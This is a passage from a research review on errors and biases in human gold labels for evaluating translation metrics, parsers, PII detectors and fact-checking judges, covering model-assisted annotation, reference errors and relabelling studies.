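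In Riley's experiment, Google's MQM raters found far more errors than the models did, whereas these ESA raters found less than a third as many as GEMBA. The two studies used overlapping material and both used GEMBA, so the most likely explanation is that the MQM raters were much more thorough. A model's draft can help a rater find many errors that a quick ESA pass would miss, but it helps a careful MQM rater less.

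The higher agreement in the table is weaker evidence of quality than Riley's, because both raters had seen the same marks. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this for scores calculated from the marks, where the correlation between raters rose from 0.327 to 0.671. They regard the scores that raters entered by hand as a fairer test, but those raters had also just seen the same highlighted words. Their comparison with WMT's own MQM scores, which other raters had produced without the model's help, is better evidence. The assisted scores correlated more closely with the WMT scores than the unassisted ones did.

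Zouhar and colleagues also checked whether raters overlook errors that the model has left unmarked. They corrupted some translations and made sure that the model's marks did not cover the corrupted passages. In their illustration, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" becomes "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Raters working with the model marked 71% of the corrupted passages, and raters working alone marked 56%. The model's marks therefore didn't seem to make raters skim the unmarked text, at least when the errors were this obvious.

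Unassisted raters left 44% of these passages unmarked, but they gave the corrupted version a lower score than the original in 86% of cases, so they had usually noticed something. ESA marks may therefore miss many errors that ESA scores reflect, which matters when researchers test a judge on finding errors. With the model's help, raters marked more of the damage but gave the corrupted version a lower score in only 76% of cases.

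The raters also accepted fewer of the model's marks after seeing it fail. They accepted 84% in the document just before a corrupted one and 73% in the document just after.

To save more money, Zouhar and colleagues suggest skipping segments in which the model finds no errors, which would cut the budget by up to 24%. In their data, this would have changed only one comparison between systems. Skipping those segments is riskier when researchers will use the labels to test judges. Raters had added at least one mark in 12% of them, and those translations would have been labeled flawless.

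### Seeing several translations at once

A rater who sees two translations of the same text side by side can check each against the other without being shown any suggested marks. If one version has "bank" and the other has "bench", the difference prompts the rater to recheck the source.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators rate WMT's 2023 news translations one at a time, as is usual, and later in pairs. The same three people rated each document both times. They agreed somewhat more about which translation was better when they saw pairs, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German.

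Two translation systems often make the same mistake in the same words, and a consistent rater should mark it in both translations. Song and colleagues took all the errors marked in words that two translations shared, and counted how often the same rater had marked those words in both. When raters worked on one translation at a time, they marked both in 27% of cases for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. A phrase can be wrong in one sentence and acceptable in another, but most of the remaining cases probably contain a label error, in which the rater either missed the mistake in one translation or marked acceptable words in the other. When raters saw the two translations together, the figures rose to 68% and 79%.

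Consistency also improved between translations the raters had not seen together, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. Comparing translations may have taught the raters to apply steadier standards. But they had also rated the same texts the year before, so practice may have contributed, as it may have in Riley's experiment.

For Chinese–English, the types of marks changed as well.

| Chinese–English marks | One translation at a time | Side by side |
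|---|---|---|
| Major accuracy errors | 2,120 | 3,027 |
| Other major errors | 610 | 475 |
| Minor errors | 10,545 | 6,277 |
| All marks | 13,275 | 9,779 |

Raters marked a larger number of serious errors of meaning and far fewer small ones. Some of the increase came from raters relabeling certain terminology and style errors as inaccurate translations. Song and colleagues read 50 segments from the system with the largest increase and found that many of the accuracy errors were ones the raters had not marked at all before.

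The fall in minor marks is harder to interpret. The raters may have dropped fussy objections after seeing that another translator had chosen the same wording, or they may have stopped marking small faults that did not help to separate the two versions. Telling which would require reading the dropped marks, and the study doesn't include that analysis. English–German shows no comparable shift, going from 9,977 marks to 9,457.

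With fewer spurious differences, the share of pairs with equal scores also rose, from 7% to 17% for Chinese–English and from 7% to 12% for English–German. Under these labels, a judge that correctly calls two translations equal would get credit for it. System rankings hardly changed, so the choice of procedure matters mainly when researchers score judges on single translations. Side-by-side marking took about 20% longer per translation.

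A newer design adapts the idea to ESA. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators up to four Japanese translations of an English text at once. Three worked best. Raters spent 54 seconds per segment, compared with 78 when they saw one translation at a time, and the typical gap between two raters' scores for the same translation narrowed from 20 points to 17 on the 100-point scale. The bias was slight, as a translation lost about half a point on average when a stronger one was beside it.

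The paper presents the new layout as a way to catch errors that otherwise go undetected, but raters marked fewer errors with it, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. They may have made fewer false marks or missed more errors. In a smaller trial, raters still saw only one translation at a time but were given clearer instructions, a tutorial and a scale with described steps. These changes raised the number of marks from 2.8 to 3.5, and the raters took slightly longer. Better instructions may therefore reduce unmarked errors more than extra columns do. WMT's 2026 campaign uses the three-column version, so the gold labels used to evaluate judges there are probably more consistent but not necessarily more complete.

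### Scoring automatic tools on revised labels

None of these translation studies scored automatic metrics against both the original and the revised labels. Two experiments in other fields made a similar comparison, and both show how a tool can score higher when raters create the labels by revising its output.

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak, Huang and colleagues studied parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Five trained annotators produced three sets of gold labels for the same 360 sentences. They corrected a colleague's analyses to make one set, the Turbo parser's output to make another, and the RBG parser's output to make the third, without knowing where each draft came from. The researchers then scored both parsers on all three sets.

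| Gold labels corrected from | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well on the human-based labels, but each scored about four points higher than the other on labels corrected from its own output. Each also scored better on labels corrected from the other's output than on the human-based ones, presumably because the parsers make some of the same mistakes and the annotators left those uncorrected. For each sentence, a fifth person who had not worked on it and did not know where the labels came from then compared them wherever they differed. These judges preferred the human-based label in 57% to 64% of cases, so the labels corrected from parser output were somewhat worse even though they raised the parsers' scores.

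Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a larger effect with crowdworkers and a more subjective task. Five workers read each excerpt from conversations about COVID vaccination and chose which themes applied, and the majority decided the labels. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from workers who had no help and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. A Llama model's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers had seen that model's suggestions. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance, all five workers endorsed 38% of them, compared with 8% when they had seen no suggestions. Anyone who did not know about the suggestions would take this agreement as a sign that the labels were reliable.

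Some of that increase may be legitimate, because workers can notice a theme they had overlooked when they see it suggested. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling speakers' traits, tried to get this benefit without the anchoring by showing annotators the model's labels only after they had recorded their own. The model did identify some examples that people had overlooked.

Professional translators checking for errors of meaning have more evidence to base their judgments on than crowdworkers choosing themes, and Riley's raters deleted or changed half of the marks that models gave them. But Berzak's annotators were also well trained, and the bias was still large enough to reverse a comparison between two tools. Zouhar and colleagues therefore advise against using their model-assisted labels to evaluate metrics. They report that both GEMBA, which runs on GPT-4, and the assisted raters ranked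 GPT-4's translations first.

Marks that people revised without a model's help avoid this problem, and Riley and colleagues propose using them as gold labels for testing metrics, especially metrics that locate errors. The researchers already have first-pass and revised marks for the same translations, from a campaign in which WMT scored dozens of metrics. Scoring those metrics against both sets would show how much the missed errors had lowered their measured accuracy, without further annotation.

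## Scoring the same output against a different human reference

If researchers score one output against two sets of gold labels, any change in its score must come from the labels. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) ran this experiment on a benchmark for finding personal data, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts. As in marking translation errors, annotators highlight stretches of text and give each one a type. But the annotators here don't rate quality, so the results apply to automatic judges only by analogy.

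### One benchmark, two sets of gold labels

The benchmark has 24,939 texts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. Two annotators, A and B, independently labelled almost every text. The records don't identify people, so A and B may each be several people. For each text, the producers released one set of labels as the gold standard. Expert reviewers also labelled about a tenth of the texts from scratch. On the 2,628 texts that have all of these labels, the experts differed from the gold standard 22.0% of the time.

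Kulshreshtha and colleagues treated A's and B's labels as the outputs of two systems and scored each against both references. They used F1 with exact matching, so a label counts only if its start, end and type all match the reference.

| | F1 against the shipped gold | F1 against the experts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
| B | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |
| A's lead over B | 2.83 | −0.12 | −2.95 |

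All three changes are statistically significant. A is clearly better than B when scored against the shipped gold labels, but the two are tied when scored against the experts' labels. In Hindi, A goes from leading by 3.97 points to trailing by 1.30. The 1.30-point deficit is within sampling error, so it doesn't show that B is better, but the 5.27-point change is too large to be chance.

When A and B highlighted exactly the same words, they gave them the same type 97% of the time. Kulshreshtha and colleagues think most disagreements were about boundaries, such as whether a title belongs to a name. If the gold has "Dr Anna Weber" and an annotator marks "Anna Weber", exact matching counts one missed item and one false one, even though the guidelines may allow either choice. So it would be wrong to conclude that 22% of the gold labels were errors. But exact matching also makes the boundary explanation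 hard to check, because it doesn't distinguish a shifted boundary from an overlooked name.

### A default that favoured one annotator

When A and B disagreed, a third round of annotation was supposed to decide the label, but between 15% and 35% of disagreements, depending on the language, never went through it. In those cases the software kept A's labels 98.7% of the time. No public description of the benchmark mentions this default, which determined the gold label for about one text in ten. Where the third round did take place, the gold label matched B's slightly more often than A's, so the bias towards A came entirely from the default.

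A was therefore scored partly against its own labels. Suppose A and B disagree on 100 texts and each is right on half of them. If the gold labels always copy A's, A scores 100% on those texts and B scores 0%. In the actual data, the gold labels matched A's exactly on 83.4% of texts and B's on 76.1%, while the experts' labels matched each of them on 70.5%. Any software tested on this benchmark would also score higher if it shared A's habits, such as whether to include titles.

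The experts agreed with the gold labels on 78.0% of texts, more often than they agreed with either A or B. If the experts were right, the gold labels were more accurate overall than either annotator's, despite the default, but they were unfair for comparing A with B.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried to remove the self-marking by dropping every text on which the gold copied A or B, which left only 135 texts. A's lead fell to almost exactly zero, as one would expect if self-marking had caused it, but the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, so this is only weak evidence for that explanation.

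Swapping references also does not reveal a bias that both share. In Swedish, A's score changed by only 0.78 points, and Swedish is the only language in which the experts, too, matched A clearly more often than B.

The size of these effects depends on this one pipeline. A and B worked for the same company under the same guidelines, and the score of independently built software might change more when the reference changes. According to the company's records, the experts' sample was random, but the researchers couldn't confirm this. A and B agreed more often on the sampled texts than on the whole collection, so the sample may understate the problem.

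### Changing the raters behind a leaderboard

When Proietti and colleagues changed which group of translators supplied the gold ratings, the ranking of the translation metrics also changed. Kulshreshtha and colleagues cite *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) for a stronger result, that leaderboard order depends more on the choice of rater than on the systems' abilities. The figures in *STABLEVAL* show a much weaker effect.

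Bonagiri and colleagues used MT-Bench, in which 65 people compared answers from six chatbots. Two raters of the same answer agreed only 53% of the time. The researchers repeatedly drew random subsets of the raters and ranked the chatbots by each subset's majority vote. The gap between a chatbot's best and worst rank averaged one place. Their method, which estimates how reliable each rater is and gives an answer partial credit when raters disagree, reduced the average gap to two-thirds of a place.

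The ranking was stable because most of the chatbots' scores were far apart. Their majority-vote scores ran from 0.08 to 0.79, though the top two, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, were 0.01 apart. On two other datasets, one on abusive messages and one on the factual accuracy of summaries, changing the raters never changed the order, but each dataset compared just two systems. Ranks varied about twice as much as the chatbots' did on a medical dataset, where two experts had rated 39 summaries from six systems.

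Drawing raters at random from one pool mainly tests for noise. It can't show how the results would change if a different kind of rater supplied all the labels. In one case, replacing crowd workers with professional translators moved a human translation from last place to second.

### Errors in reference translations

Some metrics score a translation by comparing it with a human reference translation, so an error in the reference can make the score wrong, whereas a wrong gold label only makes a correct metric look wrong.

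In the invented dataset, translation A1, "The bank lowered its interest rates on Tuesday", is flawless, while C1 reads "The bench has lowered its interest rates on Tuesday". A simple metric might count the words that each shares with the reference and compute F1.

| Reference translation | Error in the reference | A1 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank cut its interest rates on Tuesday. | none | 0.88 | 0.71 |
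| The bank cut it's interest rates on Tuesday. | grammar | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| The bank cut its leading interest on Tuesday. | terminology | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| The bench cut its interest rates on Tuesday. | mistranslation | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Each error in the reference lowers the score of the flawless translation, A1, by 0.13. The grammar and terminology errors lower C1's score by about as much, so A1 stays ahead. When the reference contains the mistranslation, C1 scores higher than A1 because C1 contains the same mistake. Reference errors therefore distort comparisons most when some of the systems make them too, which is likely with an ambiguous word like *Bank*.

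Trained metrics compare meanings instead of counting words, and many also read the source, so they could in principle ignore a faulty reference. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested this by damaging good references in seven ways and scoring the same translations against both versions. It used 705 English segments with references in German, Chinese and Korean.

MetricX-24, one of the strongest metrics the researchers tested, predicts a penalty from 0 to 25. Adding a neighbouring sentence to the reference raised the average penalty by 7.2 points, more than the MQM penalty for a major error. Reversing the meaning of the main verb, by adding or removing a "not", raised it by only 1.2. Replacing the whole reference with a translation into another language raised it by 0.8, so the metric seems to compare meaning and depend little on the reference's language.

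Kim and colleagues count a metric as failing only if a translation scores better against the damaged reference than against the clean one, so they treat a large drop in score with the damaged reference as a success. But the translation hasn't changed, so the drop is an error for someone who wants to know how good the translation is.

The researchers warn mainly about wrong names in references. Replacing the correct names with wrong ones changed which system ranked higher in up to 8 of the 36 pairs they compared. Scores from chrF, a metric that counts shared character sequences, rose by an average of 43 points out of 100 with the wrong names. This is puzzling, because wrong names alone should not make a reference resemble a translation so much more closely. Part of the effect may come from how the researchers built the damaged references.

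Errors in real references are common. Kim and colleagues collected the MQM marks that WMT's raters made on human references from 2022 to 2024. Between 19% and 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error, depending on the campaign and language pair. Some of those marks are probably false or trivial, as are some marks on machine translations. The references ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs from 2024.

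### Replacing a poor reference

Chinese–English was the exception in 2023, as the human reference lost 4.83 points per segment while the best machine translation lost 2.10. Freitag and colleagues, who ran that year's evaluation of metrics, investigated how much harm the weak reference had done.

Comparing with English–German, where the reference was better than every machine translation, gives mixed results. The table shows how well the systems' average scores on some of the metrics correlated with the human ratings.

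| Metric | Reads a reference? | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | yes | 0.990 | 0.898 |
| CometKiwi | no | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| MetricX-23 | yes | 0.977 | 0.873 |
| MetricX-23-QE | no | 0.969 | 0.859 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.917 | 0.734 |
| GEMBA-MQM | no | 0.993 | 0.991 |

COMET did better than CometKiwi, its reference-free counterpart, when the reference was good, and worse when it was poor. But the performance of the two versions of MetricX fell by almost the same amount, although one of them doesn't use a reference. Something else about the Chinese–English data must also have made it harder for some metrics.

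Freitag and colleagues held the translations and human ratings fixed and changed only the reference. For each segment, the new reference was whichever translation the raters had penalised least, whether it came from one of the systems or was the original human reference. Raters had deducted only 0.66 points per segment from the new Chinese–English reference. With it, every reference-based metric correlated better with the human ratings, both for single segments and for whole systems. For English–German, the same procedure barely changed the segment-level correlations and had a mixed effect on the system-level ones.

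The experiment is partly circular, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the references and to test the metrics. If a rater overlooked a mistake and gave a translation a perfect score, that translation could become the reference. A metric would then give the mistake a high score, which would count as agreement with the rater. Circularity is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the segment-level correlations for English–German hardly changed even though machine translations replaced the human reference on 217 of the 460 segments. The poor quality of the original Chinese–English reference probably accounts for much of the difference.

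Freitag and colleagues suggested using reference-free metrics where no good reference exists. By 2026, WMT had ten language pairs with no human reference. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes substitute references built for those pairs and six others. Seven language models translated 3,277 documents using various instructions, three reference-free metrics scored the results, and a program picked one translation for each document.

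The first version of the program sometimes picked translations in the wrong language. An automatic language check flagged 154 documents, about nine of them by mistake. Of the 198 translations that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The metrics had scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. Kanojia and colleagues added a penalty for the wrong language, and the check then flagged no documents. A reference-free metric avoids errors in the reference, but it misses some errors in translations, and a reference chosen with its help can contain those errors.

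WMT's human raters later scored the constructed references as if they came from a competing system. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation made from scratch, the constructed references averaged 78.0 out of 100 and the from-scratch translations averaged 83.7. Kanojia and colleagues then ranked 30 systems by chrF, once with each set of references. The two rankings matched the human raters' order about equally well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.83 for the constructed references and 0.82 for the from-scratch translations.

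The constructed references were worse translations but equally good for ranking systems. Many reference errors, such as the grammar and terminology errors in the invented example, probably affect all systems to a similar degree and cancel out in the comparison. Other errors favour particular systems. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the constructed references and got the highest chrF score against them, although the human raters placed it eighth.

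The check used only chrF and the six language pairs that have human translations. It left out Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian, where the program had chosen the wrong language most often. The references the program chose also varied in quality. Where it chose a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, raters scored the reference within about two points of the best systems. Where it chose one from the five openly available models, the reference scored 14 to 17 points below the best systems, and about 24 points below on transcripts of speech.

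In the same 2026 ratings, human translations made from scratch ranked first overall, ahead of every machine system. So the low ranks of human references in 2024 don't show that professional translators can no longer produce better ones.

### Errors in translated test questions

Translation errors can also distort a test that isn't meant to measure translation quality. Developers often machine-translate English exam questions to test a language model in other languages. The answer key stays the same, so if the translation changes a question's meaning, the model may lose marks for answering the translated question correctly.

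*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined school science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. In Danish, a question about a shorter stopping distance became one about a shorter stopping time. The Slovenian version of another question changed feet to metres without adjusting the calculation. The models in the sample answered the English originals correctly and the translations wrongly.

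Some errors were already in the English. One science question has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "terrestrial planets", and the German translation repeats the mistake. To separate such faults from translation errors, Thellmann and colleagues had language models mark errors in the translations, and had GPT-5.2 mark faults in the English questions. Eight other models then answered both versions. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much less often a model answered correctly when the translation had an error, controlling for faults in the English, whether the same model had solved the English version, and differences between languages, datasets and models.

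Accuracy was 6 to 8 percentage points lower on questions with a translation error, depending on which language model marked the errors. Among questions that a model had solved in English, the difference was 6 to 11 points. Accuracy was just under 4 points lower on questions with faults in the English, a difference that may be due to chance. GPT-5.2 marked at least one translation error in the questions for 63% of the translated answers. If translation errors lower accuracy on those answers by an average of 6.8 points, they lower overall accuracy by about 4.3 points.

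These estimates are correlations and could be too high or too low. A technical question may be harder to translate and also harder to answer in Danish, even if the Danish is perfect. The error marks are also unreliable. GPT-5.2's marks matched those of professional translators with an F1 of 0.55, and the other three language models reached only 0.13 to 0.23. If the marking mistakes are random, they make faulty and sound translations look more alike, and the real effect is larger than the estimate. But if a language model marks a question as mistranslated because the question is confusing, the real effect is smaller, since other models are likely to get that question wrong anyway.

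Thellmann and colleagues also predicted how the eight models would score if the translations had no errors, and the ranking was almost unchanged. They conclude that translation errors lower all models' scores by similar amounts. But their regression largely assumes this, because it estimates a single effect of translation errors for all eight models. If one model were better than the others at guessing what a garbled question meant, this analysis would not detect it.

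## Relabelling fact-checking and summary datasets and scoring the judges again

Thellmann and colleagues could only estimate how models would score on error-free questions. In fact checking, several groups have corrected the labels and scored the same judges again. This is fairly easy because the judge only has to determine whether a source text supports a statement, and a reviewer can often settle a disputed label by reading the source.

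*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) rechecked labels in four datasets from *TRUE* (2022), a collection that converts older benchmarks to yes/no labels. MNBM contains machine-written summaries of news articles, and BEGIN contains chatbot replies based on Wikipedia passages. VitaminC contains claims to check against Wikipedia, and PAWS contains pairs of sentences that may or may not mean the same thing.

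### Models flag, experts decide

The researchers drew 160 items at random from each dataset, 640 in all. GPT-4 and PaLM2, two models from 2023, each judged every item four times, with differently worded prompts. Each answer came with a probability that the text was consistent with its source, and the researchers averaged the eight probabilities. If this ensemble's answer differed from the original label, the researchers sent the item to two experts.

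In one MNBM item, the news report says police stopped a 15-year-old who was driving a tractor as a taxi for his drunk friends. The summary says police stopped the boy after he was seen "driving a taxi on a night taxi". The original label was "consistent", but the ensemble gave that label a probability of 0.19. The experts overturned it because the boy was driving a tractor.

The experts were two of the paper's authors. They saw the items in random order, without the original label or the ensemble's answer, and labelled them separately before discussing the ones they disagreed on. They presumably knew that the original label and the ensemble disagreed on every item, but not which answer came from which.

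The counts below follow from the paper's percentages. The last column is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Labels the ensemble disputed | Labels the experts overturned | Error rate in the sample | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 63 | 27 | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | 55 | 34 | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | 28 | 13 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | 36 | 10 | 6.2% | 3.0% |

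The experts overturned 84 of the 182 disputed labels, or 46%. The original labels matched the final labels on 87% of the 640 items, and the ensemble's answers matched on 85%, so replacing every label with the ensemble's answer would have made the data slightly less accurate.

Experts who tossed a coin would also have sided with the ensemble about half the time, giving an estimated error rate of 14%. Two results suggest that these experts did much better than chance. They agreed on 76% of the items before any discussion, whereas they would have agreed on 50% by tossing coins. They also sided with the ensemble more often when it was more confident, although they couldn't see its confidence. When it was over 95% confident, more than two-thirds of the labels it disputed were wrong.

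Nahum and colleagues suggest using a confidence threshold to save experts' time. But a 95% threshold would have let through the tractor item's label, which is plainly wrong. Adding models and prompts to the ensemble made it better at finding errors and made its results less variable.

### Crowdworkers and models as raters

Three crowdworkers also labelled each of 400 items. The researchers rejected almost half of all submissions for faults such as copied explanations, but agreement among the accepted labels was still close to chance, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.07 (another measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Of the texts that all three workers called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected label.

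Nahum and colleagues compare each model's agreement with itself across four prompts (a kappa of 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for PaLM2) with the experts' agreement after discussion (0.85). None of these figures measures agreement between independent raters, because the same model answered all four prompts and the experts had talked through their differences. On the disputed items, the experts had a kappa of 0.49 before discussion, and four different models had 0.39. Two of those four models were small and weak, so stronger models might agree more.

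### How the judges' scores changed

The table gives the accuracy and AUC of nine judges, measured against each set of labels. AUC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one.

| Judge | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | AUC, original labels | AUC, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
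| DeBERTa with inference training | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| PaLM2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| DeBERTa | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Correcting 84 of 640 labels can change a judge's accuracy by at most 13 percentage points. GPT-4 gained 10, so it must have been right on roughly 75 of the 84. The paper's headline claim that models may perform up to 15% better than reported corresponds to the relative increase in GPT-4's AUC, from 0.81 to 0.93.

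The two DeBERTa models did not benefit. They are small classifiers that the researchers had trained on other items from the same four datasets, with the original labels. The plain version repeated the original mistake on roughly 50 of the 84 items, as one would expect of a judge that had learned its raters' errors. Where the original labels were right, 36% of the texts were consistent with their sources, and DeBERTa labelled 35% consistent. Where the original labels were wrong, 58% were consistent, but it labelled only 36% consistent. Nahum and colleagues think it labelled too few texts consistent because it was trained on flawed labels.

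Correcting the labels clearly raised the prompted models' scores, but whether it changed the winner depends on the measure. The paper ranks the judges by AUC, and on that measure GPT-4 moves from third place to first and plain DeBERTa from second to eighth. By accuracy, the DeBERTa model with extra training in inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) comes first with both the original and the corrected labels.

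### Summaries rated from 1 to 5

Nahum and colleagues also tried their method on SummEval, the news summaries that Narayanan used, which experts and crowdworkers had rated from 1 to 5 for four qualities. Graded ratings are harder to call wrong, since a reviewer who would give a 5 can hardly call a 4 an error. The researchers therefore counted a disagreement only if the ensemble, which for this dataset was GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, differed from the label by more than one point. A stricter rule would have flagged over half the data.

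They treated the crowdworkers' median rating as the label under test and the experts' median as the gold label. When the ensemble and the crowd disagreed, the experts were more often closer to the ensemble, at every level of confidence. Models can therefore flag poor crowd ratings. The original paper, *SummEval* (2020), describes one kind of error in these ratings, in which crowdworkers treated bad writing as a factual problem, while the experts lowered the fluency score.

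None of this reveals errors in the expert ratings, which researchers normally use to test judges. Nahum and colleagues say they do not claim to have found label errors in SummEval.

The yes/no version of SummEval in *TRUE* counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 for consistency. A summary rated 5, 5 and 4 is therefore labelled "inconsistent", even though its median rating is 5, the best possible score. A reviewer may reject that label although no expert made a mistake. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) points out that the definitions of consistency also differ. SummEval's experts had to consider whether a summary reproduced all facts accurately, while TRUE's definition excludes personal and social statements.

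Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, relabelled part of this yes/no version, along with 235 summaries from an older dataset called QAGS-C. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary, and two authors reviewed cases where the models and the label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 87% of cases on SummEval and 71% on QAGS-C. On QAGS-C, the new labels raised GPT-5 Mini's measured accuracy from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%.

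The paper's corrected SummEval scores, 91.0% for GPT-5 Mini and 90.7% for Gemini, cannot be right. The paper also reports that both models match the corrected label on 92.4% of summaries, so neither can have an accuracy below that. The reviewers covered only the first 100 of 242 disputed summaries, and the paper assumes the rest would follow the same pattern. Applying their decisions in the same proportions to all 242 gives about 94% for GPT-5 Mini and 97% for Gemini. That would reverse the order on the original labels, where GPT-5 Mini led by 88.7% to 86.9%.

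Even the recalculated figures are probably too high. The reviewers could see both models' answers and explanations, and they applied their own idea of unsupported content instead of the original guidelines. When they could not agree, they took a vote in which each model's answer counted as much as a reviewer's.

### Separating wrong labels from ambiguous ones

A yes/no label can also be open to dispute because the item has no clear answer. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) separated such items from clear labelling mistakes in a sample from 14 fact-checking benchmarks.

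Seo and colleagues first had a language model discard statements that nobody could check as written, such as those with an unexplained "it" or "this". This removed about 42% of the examples. Nahum's experts corrected the label of the BEGIN reply "She is the nominee in 2016", which they judged consistent with a passage about Hillary Clinton. Seo's filter would probably have discarded that item, because the reply does not say who "she" is.

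After further filtering, 1,749 items remained, half of them labelled as supported by their documents. The researchers then narrowed these down in three steps:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every item and explained their answers. At least one of them contradicted the label on about 40% of the items.
2. GPT-4o mini checked whether each explanation covered the whole statement, matched its own verdict and reasoned soundly. The researchers kept only explanations that passed all three checks, which left 344 items, or 19.7% of the data.
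3. Two of the paper's authors, from a group of five, read each remaining item with the model's explanation. They decided whether the explanation was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

An item counted as mislabelled if both reviewers accepted the explanation and saw nothing debatable. This was true of 117 items, about 6.7% of the 1,749. In another 68 cases the model was wrong, and the remaining 159, or 9.1%, counted as ambiguous. The reviewers' answers initially matched on only 52.4% of the items, so the researchers reviewed many of the mismatches again.

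Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 wrong labels and moved the ambiguous items into a separate set, GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 items form a set called ClearFacts. Both error rates are minimums, because nobody inspected the other 80% of the data. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying the rates to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the data first.

One GrayFacts item shows that ambiguous items can be hard to distinguish from labelling errors. The document gives the average weight of an American man as 197.9 pounds, and the statement gives it as "around 198 pounds". GPT-4o judged the statement supported, and the item was presumably flagged because the original label said otherwise. The reviewers classed it as numerical ambiguity. But "around 198" is an ordinary way to report 197.9, so many people would call the original label wrong. GPT-4o would have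 gained a point if the label had been corrected, but the item was removed instead.

Another item shows why people had to make the final decision. It was a statement that the infection rates of vaccinated and other patients in a malaria vaccine trial differed by 0.643. The statement was correct, since the trial's table showed that 5 of the 14 vaccinated patients and all 6 of the others caught malaria. GPT-4o counted 13 vaccinated patients, got 0.615 and rejected the statement, but its explanation passed all three automatic checks.

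### Correcting labels and dropping items

Seo and colleagues measure judges by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "not supported". They report it for the original set, for ClearFacts and for GrayFacts with its original labels. They don't report what dropping the ambiguous items would have done on its own, but one can estimate it. GrayFacts is a tenth the size of ClearFacts, so if F1 averaged across items as accuracy does, then:

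score with ambiguous items dropped ≈ 1.1 × original score − 0.1 × GrayFacts score

For OpenAI's o1, this is 1.1 × 72.7 − 0.1 × 9.4, or 79.0. F1 doesn't average exactly this way, so the third column of the table is approximate.

| Judge | Original set | Ambiguous items dropped (estimate) | Labels also corrected (ClearFacts) | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 80.9 | 86.0 | 1, 1 |
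| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 2, 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 3, 2 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 77.0 | 82.9 | 4, 3 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 5, 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 | 75.0 | 81.2 | 6, 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 73.4 | 79.5 | 7, 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 72.8 | 78.1 | 8, 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 9, 9 |

Each step accounts for about half of the rise. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact checking, fell in the ranking, while the other judges stayed in the same order relative to each other. Dropping the ambiguous items was probably enough to put o1 ahead of MiniCheck, and correcting the labels put the two R1 models ahead of it as well.

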